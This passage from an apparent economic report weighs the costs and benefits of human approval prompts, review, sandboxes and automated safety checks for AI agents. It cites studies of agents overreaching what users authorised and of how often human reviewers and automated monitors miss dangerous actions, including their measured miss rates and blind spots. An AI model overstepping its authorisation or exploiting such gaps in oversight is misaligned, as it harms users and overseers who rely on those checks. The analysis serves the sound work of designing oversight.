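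These shares allow an estimate of how much a stricter rule would have reduced output. Multiplying total volume by the share reviewed shows that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. If they could not have reviewed any more, requiring the old 89% coverage would have cut output by 24%, and requiring the old share with written comments would have cut it by 46%.

Both numbers probably overstate the loss. Reviewers could have approved more pull requests without comment, and the company could have asked more of its developers to review. The estimate also covers only review after the agent has finished, so it includes reviewers' time and the delay before merging but not the stops during a run. He and colleagues found that pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than others by the same developer in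 the same month, after adjusting for size. These pull requests went through no more rounds of revision, so rework doesn't seem to explain the difference.

The cost of a review rule also depends on how much AI adds to output. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A company that mostly maintains old software therefore has much less output to lose from a review rule.

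*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests made by a person working with AI in open-source projects had no outside review or comment. Requiring a second person to review these pull requests would add a new labor cost.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The decline in human review is clearest among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators". Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% when the analysis followed the same set of active repositories.

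People at the largest AI companies read a tiny fraction of what their agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calculates from Anthropic's published figures that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. The reviewed transcripts make up roughly 0.0001% of all agent activity, or less. At an hour each, those 50 reviews take slightly more than one full-time employee. Requiring a person to spend ten minutes on every flagged transcript would take about 417 full-time employees. The labour cost of oversight at such a company depends almost entirely on how much people are required to read.

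### How much of the lost work would have reached users

A delay in approving a pull request matters less if something else would have held up the finished product anyway. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and compared how their output changed.

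Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from code completion to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits. They worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are finished versions for people to use. Demirer and colleagues attribute these smaller increases to the human work that remains at each later stage, including review.

Their model describes this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. An elasticity near zero means that each is almost useless without more of the other. As an illustration, take one stage where AI output and human effort start with equal weight in the model. If AI output grows to *x* times its old level and human effort stays the same, the result grows to

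(0.5*x*⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

times its old level. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. With 2.8 times the AI output, the stage produces 24% more. With unlimited AI output, it produces only 26% more, because people have become the whole constraint.

This is the best evidence that human work limits software output, but it can't isolate the cost of review because the human work in the model also includes deciding what to build and preparing it for release. A developer may also make many more commits for the same change, which would widen the gap even if no one was waiting. The data exclude most software that companies build for their own use, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly.

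They also looked at four app marketplaces, where new apps became more common but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data can't distinguish the two. Faster approval would not have helped much in either case.

Demirer and colleagues' results offer a rough way to convert Anthropic's figure into software releases. Agents that work alongside a developer raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. If removing approval prompts raised the two in the same proportion, 25% more pull requests would mean about 8% more releases. A team whose approval prompts reduce its pull requests by a fifth might therefore lose only about 7% of its releases.

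### Review that would remain without a rule

A company may need human review because a rule requires it or because its agents make too many mistakes. Repealing the rule would eliminate only the first kind of review, so an estimate that counts all review as a cost of the rule is too high.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much human review can be needed solely because agents are unreliable. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and answers with confidence below a chosen level would go to a clinician. The aim was to get at least 76% of cases right with as little review as possible.

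GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach the same target reliability, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician for 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6%, so GPT-5.4 required about a third more human work.

A gain of about three percentage points seems to require surprisingly little clinician review. Chatrath and colleagues chose each confidence level on half of the cases and required 81% accuracy there, in case accuracy was lower on the other half. They assumed that a clinician gets 90% of reviewed cases right. If cases went to the clinician at random, either model would need review for about 48% of them. Using confidence scores to select likely mistakes reduces that share, and Sonnet 5's scores were better at identifying them.

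No clinician reviewed these cases, and most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells evaluation services to AI developers. The result also depends heavily on the target. With a target of 85%, every system would need review for more than 90% of cases.

If a law required a clinician to check every case, a hospital using GPT-5.4 would have to add review for the remaining 60.8%, and one using Sonnet 5 for the remaining 70.4%. The rule would cost the Sonnet 5 hospital more because its agent better recognises its own mistakes and so needed less review before the law.

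In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

An intervention could be a correction, an answer to a question or a grant of access, and the published rate doesn't distinguish between them or include how long the agent waited. If an agent finishes such a task in an hour and waits ten minutes for help, it produces 86% of what it would without the wait. If it waits 14 hours overnight, it produces 7%. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's success charts exclude uncertain outcomes, so the actual need for help could differ. The rate shows that people remain necessary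 on many long tasks, but it can't be converted into a percentage of lost output.

Agents also wait while users decide what to do next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to around 10 actions. Even without approval prompts, the agent would still have to wait for those instructions.

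The same data help to fill in the waiting-time formula. A session with four instructions and 10 actions per instruction has about 40 actions. If 7.2% of them needed approval, as in OpenAI's illustrative flow, the user would see about three prompts, or 20 if half needed approval. The averages also suggest that the Bun port took about 2.2 million actions, compared with the earlier estimate of 1.9 million, which used Anthropic's averages for expert users.

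### A range for software work

| Source | Result | Cost it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 25% more pull requests in auto mode | Waiting, lost concentration and tasks never started | Users chose the mode, and the seller counted |
| McKinsey | Oversight is 70–75% of variable running cost in a banking task | Reviewers' time | No sample or method |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer at 2.09 times baseline; human review down from 89% to 68% | Reviewers' time and delay before merging | One company, and developers chose when to adopt |
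| Demirer and colleagues | 180% more commits but 30% more releases | All human work after coding | Doesn't isolate review |
| Chatrath and colleagues | 39.2% or 29.6% of cases need review | Reviewers' time that unreliability requires | Assumes how accurate reviewers are |
| OpenAI, as reported by eWeek | Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed intervention | Waiting and reviewers' time, combined | No duration or reason for the interventions |
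| European Commission (2021) | €5,000–8,000 a year per system | Reviewers' time | Predates current agents |

For a software team whose members are at work while their agents run, a defensible estimate is that human approval reduces its pull requests by 0 to 25%. The lower end is 0 because Anthropic's whole figure may reflect who chose auto mode. The upper end is slightly above the 20% loss that the figure implies at face value, and close to the 24% that the company in He and colleagues' study might have lost by keeping its old review coverage.

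Someone who needs a single number could use 10%. He et al. found a raw increase of 109%, which shrank to 46% once they accounted for company-wide trends and compared developers with themselves. If Anthropic's 25% shrank in the same proportion, it would become about 11%, which is a loss of roughly 10%. The two figures have different biases, so 10% is a guess rather than a correction of Anthropic's figure.

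The loss in finished software is probably smaller. If the ratio between pull requests and releases that Demirer and colleagues found applies here, losing 0 to 25% of pull requests means losing about 0 to 9% of releases, and the single estimate becomes about 3% of releases.

This range does not cover agents that could work overnight. Vorwerck describes one at Nuro that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had stopped to ask for approval in the first few minutes, while everyone was asleep, it would probably have produced none. A company that relies on such runs should count how many would stop for approval and how long each would wait, because averages from daytime users will greatly understate its loss.

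## What human reviewers catch, and the net cost

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses a harmful action. A software team that completes 10% fewer pull requests because of these prompts still benefits overall if a reviewer stops the agent from deleting the customer database, but it gains nothing if the reviewer approves the deletion.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

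The largest test is Anthropic's 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers, hired by a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if they did.

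Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the commands testers reviewed (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the check would have allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but not most of the misses, since even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. On these figures, showing people fewer prompts would only bring the refusal rate back to about 17%. The simulated reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* catches everything until it tires, so it starts out far more reliable than these testers did.

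With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved like real users. They had less reason to be careful than a programmer working on her own code, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also chose the commands and sells the product that replaces the reviewer. The 89% covers only clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't include the check's errors on ordinary work.

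Developers' own accounts make the low figure easier to believe. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from a volunteer sample, but people have little reason to overstate how often they skip close review.

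### What approval rates can show

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. We can't tell from this rate alone how carefully they review them, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were harmful. Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex, which may well be true.

The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users have written their own rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program to run, which in practice permits almost anything.

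Some users later regret approving an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on agents' access to file systems, examined 290 reports and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

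Users treat plans differently and reject 39% of them. Plans are in ordinary language and arrive while users are still thinking about what they want. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily prevent an accident. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% when it is about to run a risky command.

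Reviewing an agent's plan is well timed, because failed runs tend to go wrong early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed agent runs back to the first error. The median first error came 18% of the way through the run, and most of these errors were bad decisions or invented facts. A language model did the tracing, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

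### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7 for severity. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

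These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flag each mode. If they flagged 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 0.63 flagged sessions with harm per 10,000 in manual mode and 0.72 in auto mode. Auto mode would then look slightly worse. If the flagging rates were reversed, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it appears.

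Some users, like the engineer at Gusto, also keep manual approval for their riskiest work, where a mistake scores higher. The comparison shows that serious harm occurs in sessions with manual approval, but not that auto mode would have prevented it.

### Reviewers who meet errors more often

People did much better in a study by an independent researcher with no product to sell. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They took 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, about 8 seconds each, and wrongly blocked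 about 6% of the actions the task required.

Some of the overreach was harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the overreach. Another group saw only 10 prompts because a model had approved the other 8 actions, yet it blocked slightly less overreach, at 53.9%. Having fewer prompts didn't make people more careful in a session lasting about two minutes.

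The prompt's content seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43% with the exact details of the action, 33% with the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, and 24% when the researchers arranged the same information around the combined effect of those steps.

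Reviewers did better with the last design than with the conventional prompt, but their median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33, and they refused 14% of harmless requests instead of 8%. Hossain and colleagues designed that interface themselves, and its advantage over the plain log may be due to chance.

Better presentation doesn't always help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser much as a person would. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them reached the right answer.

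In the final study, participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, and spent nearly four minutes on each. Some answers came with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and the rest came with the old display. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. With the new one, their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

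Programmers checking an agent's code were just as confident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The programmers did more than the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that exposed the defect. Tasks where they caught the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for tasks where they missed it. The 7 advanced programmers fixed 57% of their defects, while the 6 beginners fixed 17%.

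| Study | What people judged | Share harmful or wrong | Share caught | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts in a coding session | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan | Actions by a personal assistant | 39% | 60% | 8 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Requests from an agent | 50% | 45% | 16 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, last design | Requests from an agent | 50% | 76% | 33 seconds |
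| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Finished answers | 50% | 54% | 4 minutes |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with a hidden defect | One task in three | 39% | 6 to 11 minutes |

In the last two rows, people reviewed finished work, where errors are harder to spot than dangerous commands. They still caught a larger share than Anthropic's testers did, probably in part because errors were common. Someone who finds an error in every second or third item learns to look for them, whereas a programmer may approve thousands of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. The smaller studies therefore probably overstate what people catch in ordinary use. Anthropic's study probably understates it because its testers had nothing at stake.

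### Paying people to stay alert

As agents improve, harmful requests become rarer and reviewers have less reason to read carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a hint of this within a single session. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the real drop may be smaller.

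Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the pay needed for consistent human oversight rises sharply as AI errors become rare, according to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. A rational manager may then delay adopting the AI, use it without oversight, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Suppose an employer can't see whether a reviewer is reading the requests, so he pays her a bonus for each day without an accident. Reading carefully takes effort she values at $20 a day and prevents every accident. If the agent makes a harmful request one day in ten, a careless reviewer still collects the bonus nine days in ten, so reading carefully is worthwhile for her only if the bonus is at least $200 a day. If the agent improves and makes a harmful request one day in a hundred, the bonus has to be at least $2,000 a day.

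The employer could avoid this by planting fake dangerous requests, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and paying the reviewer for each one she refuses. He could also ask her to check only the tasks where the agent is likely to fail. Bastani and Cachon favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check.

### The loss at which an approval pays for itself

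Let *c* be the cost of one approval, including the agent's wait, and let *p* be the share of requests that would cause harm. Let *q* be the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and *H* the loss from one harmful action. The net cost of an approval is then

*c* − *pqH*

Approval breaks even when *H* = *c*/(*pq*). The earlier cost model is the special case where the reviewer catches everything (*q* = 1), with *L* = *pH* as the expected harm from an unreviewed action.

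An approval cost $1.50 in the earlier example, with the reviewer's time at $1 a minute and the agent's waiting at $0.50. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of requests that are harmful, so this example assumes 1 in 10,000. With a catch rate of 13.6%, approval breaks even when one harmful action costs $1.50/(0.0001 × 0.136), or about $110,000.

Now suppose a company requires approval only for irreversible actions, which make up 100 of the 10,000 requests and include the harmful one. The reviewer takes two minutes to notice each request and four minutes to review it. Her time costs $4 and the agent's wait costs $3, so each approval costs $7. If she catches 60% of harmful requests, a rate between the 54% and 76% found in the user studies, the break-even loss is $7/(0.01 × 0.6), or about $1,200.

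| What the person reviews | Cost per approval | Harmful requests | Share caught | Break-even loss per harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request, at the testers' average | $1.50 | 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | $110,000 |
| Every request, after 50 or more prompts | $1.50 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $300,000 |
| Every request, at the rate in Yan's study | $1.50 | 1 in 10,000 | 59.6% | $25,000 |
| Irreversible requests, carelessly | $7 | 1 in 100 | 13.6% | $5,100 |
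| Irreversible requests, carefully | $7 | 1 in 100 | 60% | $1,200 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing what to review. If a reviewer is no more alert than Anthropic's testers but sees only the irreversible requests, the break-even loss falls from $110,000 to $5,100, even though each approval costs more than four times as much. But if half of the harmful actions are among the requests the careful reviewer never sees, her break-even loss doubles to about $2,300.

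The results are just as sensitive to the assumed share of harmful requests. If that share were ten times as high, both overall (1 in 1,000) and among irreversible requests, every figure in the last column would fall by 90%. At the original share, a programmer who watches the screen and answers in 8 seconds uses only about $0.20 of her time per approval, so with a 13.6% catch rate she breaks even at about $15,000. Mistaken refusals raise the figures. If people refuse 8% of harmless requests, as they did with the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, and each refusal wastes $5 of work, the first row rises from $110,000 to about $140,000.

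All of these figures compare human approval with no check. A company that already uses an automated check gains less from adding a person. Anthropic's study included 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers caught 6 (0.57%) that the automated check would have missed. At that rate, having a person approve every request as well breaks even only if a dangerous command would cause a loss of about $2.6 million.

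Careful review of irreversible actions is easier to justify on cost. If the check misses 11% of harmful requests and the reviewer catches 60% of those, her work breaks even at about $11,000, assuming the requests it misses are no harder for her to catch than the others. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Having people approve plans can pay for itself even if it prevents no accidents. If a reviewer takes two minutes to notice a plan and ten to read it, the review costs $16 at the same rates. If people reject 39% of plans, each rejection has to save an average of about $41 to cover that cost, equivalent to 41 minutes of the reviewer's time. Stopping an agent from spending an afternoon on the wrong approach would easily save that much, although some rejections are mistaken.

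The same limit can therefore have a positive or a negative net cost, depending on the actions it covers. If a harmful action costs $20,000 and there is no automated check, approving all 10,000 requests costs $15,000 and prevents $2,700 of expected loss at the testers' catch rate, for a net cost of about $12,300. Careful approval of only the 100 irreversible requests costs $700 and prevents $12,000 of expected loss, for a net saving of $11,300. Careful approval breaks even when the harmful action would cost about $1,200. If the action would cost less, such as a bad edit that the agent can undo from a saved copy, the company loses money by asking for approval.

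## The cost of narrow permissions and automated checks

Careful human approval is worth its cost for irreversible actions, but a company can limit most of what an agent does without asking a person each time. Narrow permissions block some actions, and an automated check decides on others in seconds. The agent waits far less than it would for human approval, but narrow permissions also block useful work, and someone has to maintain them.

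### What each permission rules out

An isolated workspace, or sandbox, lets the agent change files in only one place. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the operating system enforces this boundary, so it also covers any program the agent starts. The agent can't install software for the whole computer or edit a neighbouring project. The default sandbox in Zed, a code editor, also blocks writing to the folder that holds a project's version history, so the agent can't commit its own work.

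Sandboxes take a lot of engineering. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding agent, spent three months rolling one out and had to build it differently for each operating system. A simple sandbox breaks many ordinary test and build commands because they need unexpected privileges. Stronger isolation causes other problems. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated separate computer). In an early version, the whole product became unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Customers' security software also can't monitor activity inside it, so administrators have to export its logs afterwards.

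A list of allowed commands lets the agent do routine work, such as running a project's tests, without asking. But it excludes any tool that nobody thought to list, and someone has to update it when the team's tools change. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, described this to Vorwerck as a tedious cycle of editing lists by hand and seeing combined commands rejected. Broad rules, like those many Claude Code users have written, need less upkeep. However, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise ones, such as allowing "cargo test", which runs one kind of test, instead of "python". Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company chose isolation over very detailed command lists.

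An agent with read-only credentials can find a wrong invoice but can't correct it. IT staff also have to maintain a separate account for the agent and decide which systems it can read. But restricting access can increase the total work agents do because, as Anthropic points out, a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data. Cowork also has an intermediate setting that lets the agent edit files but not delete them.

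If a company separates test data from production data, the agent works on a copy and its mistakes don't reach customers. But the agent then can't update live records or investigate a fault that appears only in them. Someone also has to keep the copy realistic and remove personal details from it. The agent's credentials must not give it access to the live system, because an agent can mistake a shared resource for a test one.

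Blocking internet access stops agents from reading online documentation, calling outside services and downloading software libraries. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes an experiment where agents could have found the test problems online. The researchers left the connection on because the agents needed to install software. They turned off the search tool, but relied on an instruction, not a technical limit, to keep the agents off the internet. A company can instead allow only approved websites, but someone has to maintain the list.

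### How far isolation reduces prompts

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84% in its internal use, but gave no sample size or time period. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its other agents, and that most of the remaining stops are requests for internet access.

In the earlier example, an hour-long task had 20 prompts and the agent produced 56% of its potential output. It would produce 68% with 40% fewer prompts, and 89% with 84% fewer.

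The two percentages may have different baselines, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is better. Anthropic's baseline was a default that asked for approval before most commands, while Cursor doesn't say what its other users had already allowed. Only about a third of eligible requests at Cursor used the sandbox, and the users who made them may have been doing different work. In OpenAI's illustrative flow, 92.8% of actions stayed inside the sandbox, but that figure isn't comparable with either percentage because many of those actions would have needed no approval anyway.

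### How task success changes when agents lose access

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the effect of lost access. Accomplish AI funded the study and employs the researchers. Twelve coding agents attempted 89 command-line tasks three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the agent had administrator rights, an open network and write access to the whole computer. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level also made system folders read-only and limited the network to 205 websites, mostly ones developers commonly use.

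Every agent succeeded less often at the strictest level than at the loosest, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its model cost between 16% and 167% more to run. The largest cost increase, for xAI's Grok 4.5, was about 87 cents per task, less than the $1.50 that one approval cost in the earlier example, so the failed tasks probably matter more than the added running costs.

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible. Six required changes to protected system folders, and one required a file from a blocked website.

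| Restriction | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. Few companies would give an agent those rights, so for most the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The remaining limits lowered results by 1.8 points on tasks that were still possible, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

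The restrictions also slowed successful runs, which took 13% longer at the strictest level than at the loosest. If failed runs slowed equally, an agent working nonstop would finish about 21% fewer of these tasks. That is close to the 20% loss that Anthropic's pull-request figure implies for approval prompts, even though no run in this test waited for human approval.

Most of the drop in success was predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest limits. Success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks where it did, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a new solution. A company could therefore rerun some of its finished work under proposed limits before imposing them on its agents. The agents will probably lose the most on the kinds of tasks that break.

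Network limits caused the most refused actions. Of 2,051 runs with complete logs at the strictest level, 675 hit at least one limit and 500 hit the network limit, averaging 10.5 refusals each. Because the strictest level added several limits at once, the study can't show how much of the drop in success was due to the network limit.

The losses might be smaller in a well-designed product. The agents in this test saw only ordinary system errors and had nobody to ask for an exception. At Cursor, agents at first kept retrying blocked commands, but Haugland reports that they recovered much better once the error message included the limit and, in some cases, a suggestion to ask for more access. Some of the benchmark's automatic graders also rejected valid work because the agent had put it in an unexpected folder. On one task, correcting the grader raised the success rate at the strictest level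 from 0% to 80.6%.

Davidovich and colleagues didn't test command lists, read-only credentials or separate test data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on criteria for evaluating narrow permissions, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Until someone publishes these measurements, a company has to count refused requests in its own logs and ask its staff which tasks they no longer give to agents.

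### How an automated check decides

An automated check can allow an action, block it or pass it to a person. In Claude Code, some actions skip the check, and the rest go through a fast filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully before deciding whether to block it. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the session if the agent is running without an interface for asking a person, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

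OpenAI's Codex also stops after three refusals in a row, but its other limit is 10 refusals in the last 50 reviews. In the illustrative flow from Trębacz and colleagues, the check refused 7 of the 720 actions it reviewed. The agent found another way to continue after four of them and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 were actions that someone had refused or flagged afterwards, so the sample excludes any that nobody noticed.

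Anthropic could have missed fewer overreaching actions by accepting more wrongful blocks. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, or 85 in every 1,000 instead of 4.

Later results are better, but they come from synthetic cases. Anthropic reports that changes made after testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, cut the miss rate on attacks from 12% to 7%, and warns that this is not the rate in real use. OpenAI's check rejected 90.3% of overreaching actions.

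Gusto's experience suggests that blocks are fairly rare in everyday work. In one team's own analysis, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial, though Vorwerck doesn't report how many were mistaken. If a session has 40 actions, as in the averages from Anthropic's usage data, wrongly blocking 0.4% of them would affect about 15% of sessions. Either Gusto's rate of wrongful blocks was lower than in Anthropic's test or its sessions were shorter.

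### The delay in a 1,000-action task

If 0.4% of ordinary actions are wrongly blocked, a task with 1,000 of them has about four wrongful blocks. The number would be lower if Anthropic's sample contained only actions that reached the check, because file reads and ordinary edits skip it. Anthropic says the agent needs a single retry after a wrongful block. Suppose each retry takes a minute, each check takes two seconds, and the agent performs 280 actions an hour, as in the earlier example. A person again takes two minutes to notice a prompt and 20 seconds to decide.

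| Actions that need a decision | Delay with approval prompts | Delay with an automated check | Output with prompts | Output with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (7.2%) | 2.8 hours | 6 minutes | 56% | 97% |
| 500 (half) | 19.4 hours | 21 minutes | 16% | 91% |

The two-second figure is a guess, because Anthropic says only that auto mode may have a small effect on speed and cost. But the check would have to take more than two minutes per action to cause as much delay as the person in this example.

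Wrongful blocks can still stop very long tasks. If 0.4% of actions are wrongly blocked, a session reaches the 20-block limit after about 5,000 actions, or 18 hours at this pace. An unattended session would then end even if the agent had done nothing wrong. Codex's rule avoids this problem because it counts only recent refusals, so scattered mistakes don't add up.

An agent working overnight can also stop to ask the user a question. In OpenAI's illustrative flow, this happens about once every 3,300 actions. If these stops come at random, 57% of ten-hour runs would include at least one. The agent would still work for nearly seven hours on average before stopping, compared with about three minutes when it needs approval 20 times an hour.

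The check also costs little relative to the harm it prevents. In the earlier break-even example, one request in 10,000 was harmful and each minute of the agent's waiting cost $0.50. Checking all 10,000 requests would cost about $167 in delay, and 40 wrongful blocks would add $20. If the check catches 83% of harmful actions, it breaks even when a harmful action would cause a loss of about $225. Human approval at the paid testers' catch rate breaks even at $110,000. Computing costs of a cent per check would raise the check's break-even loss to about $350.

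With a miss rate of 30% instead of 17%, the check would still break even at about $270. So the uncertainty from having only 52 cases hardly affects whether the check is worth running, but it greatly affects the estimate of how much harm remains.

### Where a person is still worth the cost

Narrow permissions and automated checks fail in different ways from a tired reviewer. An agent confined to a sandbox can still delete the wrong file or spend hours fixing the wrong bug. OpenAI notes that its check evaluates only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, so it never reviews these mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The same model also checks every session, so one blind spot can affect many customers at once, whereas two human reviewers may make different mistakes.

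Removing the prompts also removes a person who might notice a problem that no rule covers. A programmer approving a harmless command may realise that the agent has misunderstood the task. Without the prompts, she may not find out until the agent finishes. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so the delays in the table overstate the benefit of removing the prompts by an unknown amount.

Some companies combine these limits and keep a person in the loop for particular actions. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

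Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally is more credible because it runs against the company's commercial interest in selling agents that work without interruption. The March error rates also support it. In the earlier example, adding careful review of irreversible actions to an automated check broke even if a harmful action cost about $11,000, assuming that the check missed 11% of harmful actions. The break-even cost is about $6,900 at a miss rate of 17%, and ranges from $13,000 at 9% to $3,900 at 30%. Losing a production database could easily cost more than that.

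## Who gains from removing approval

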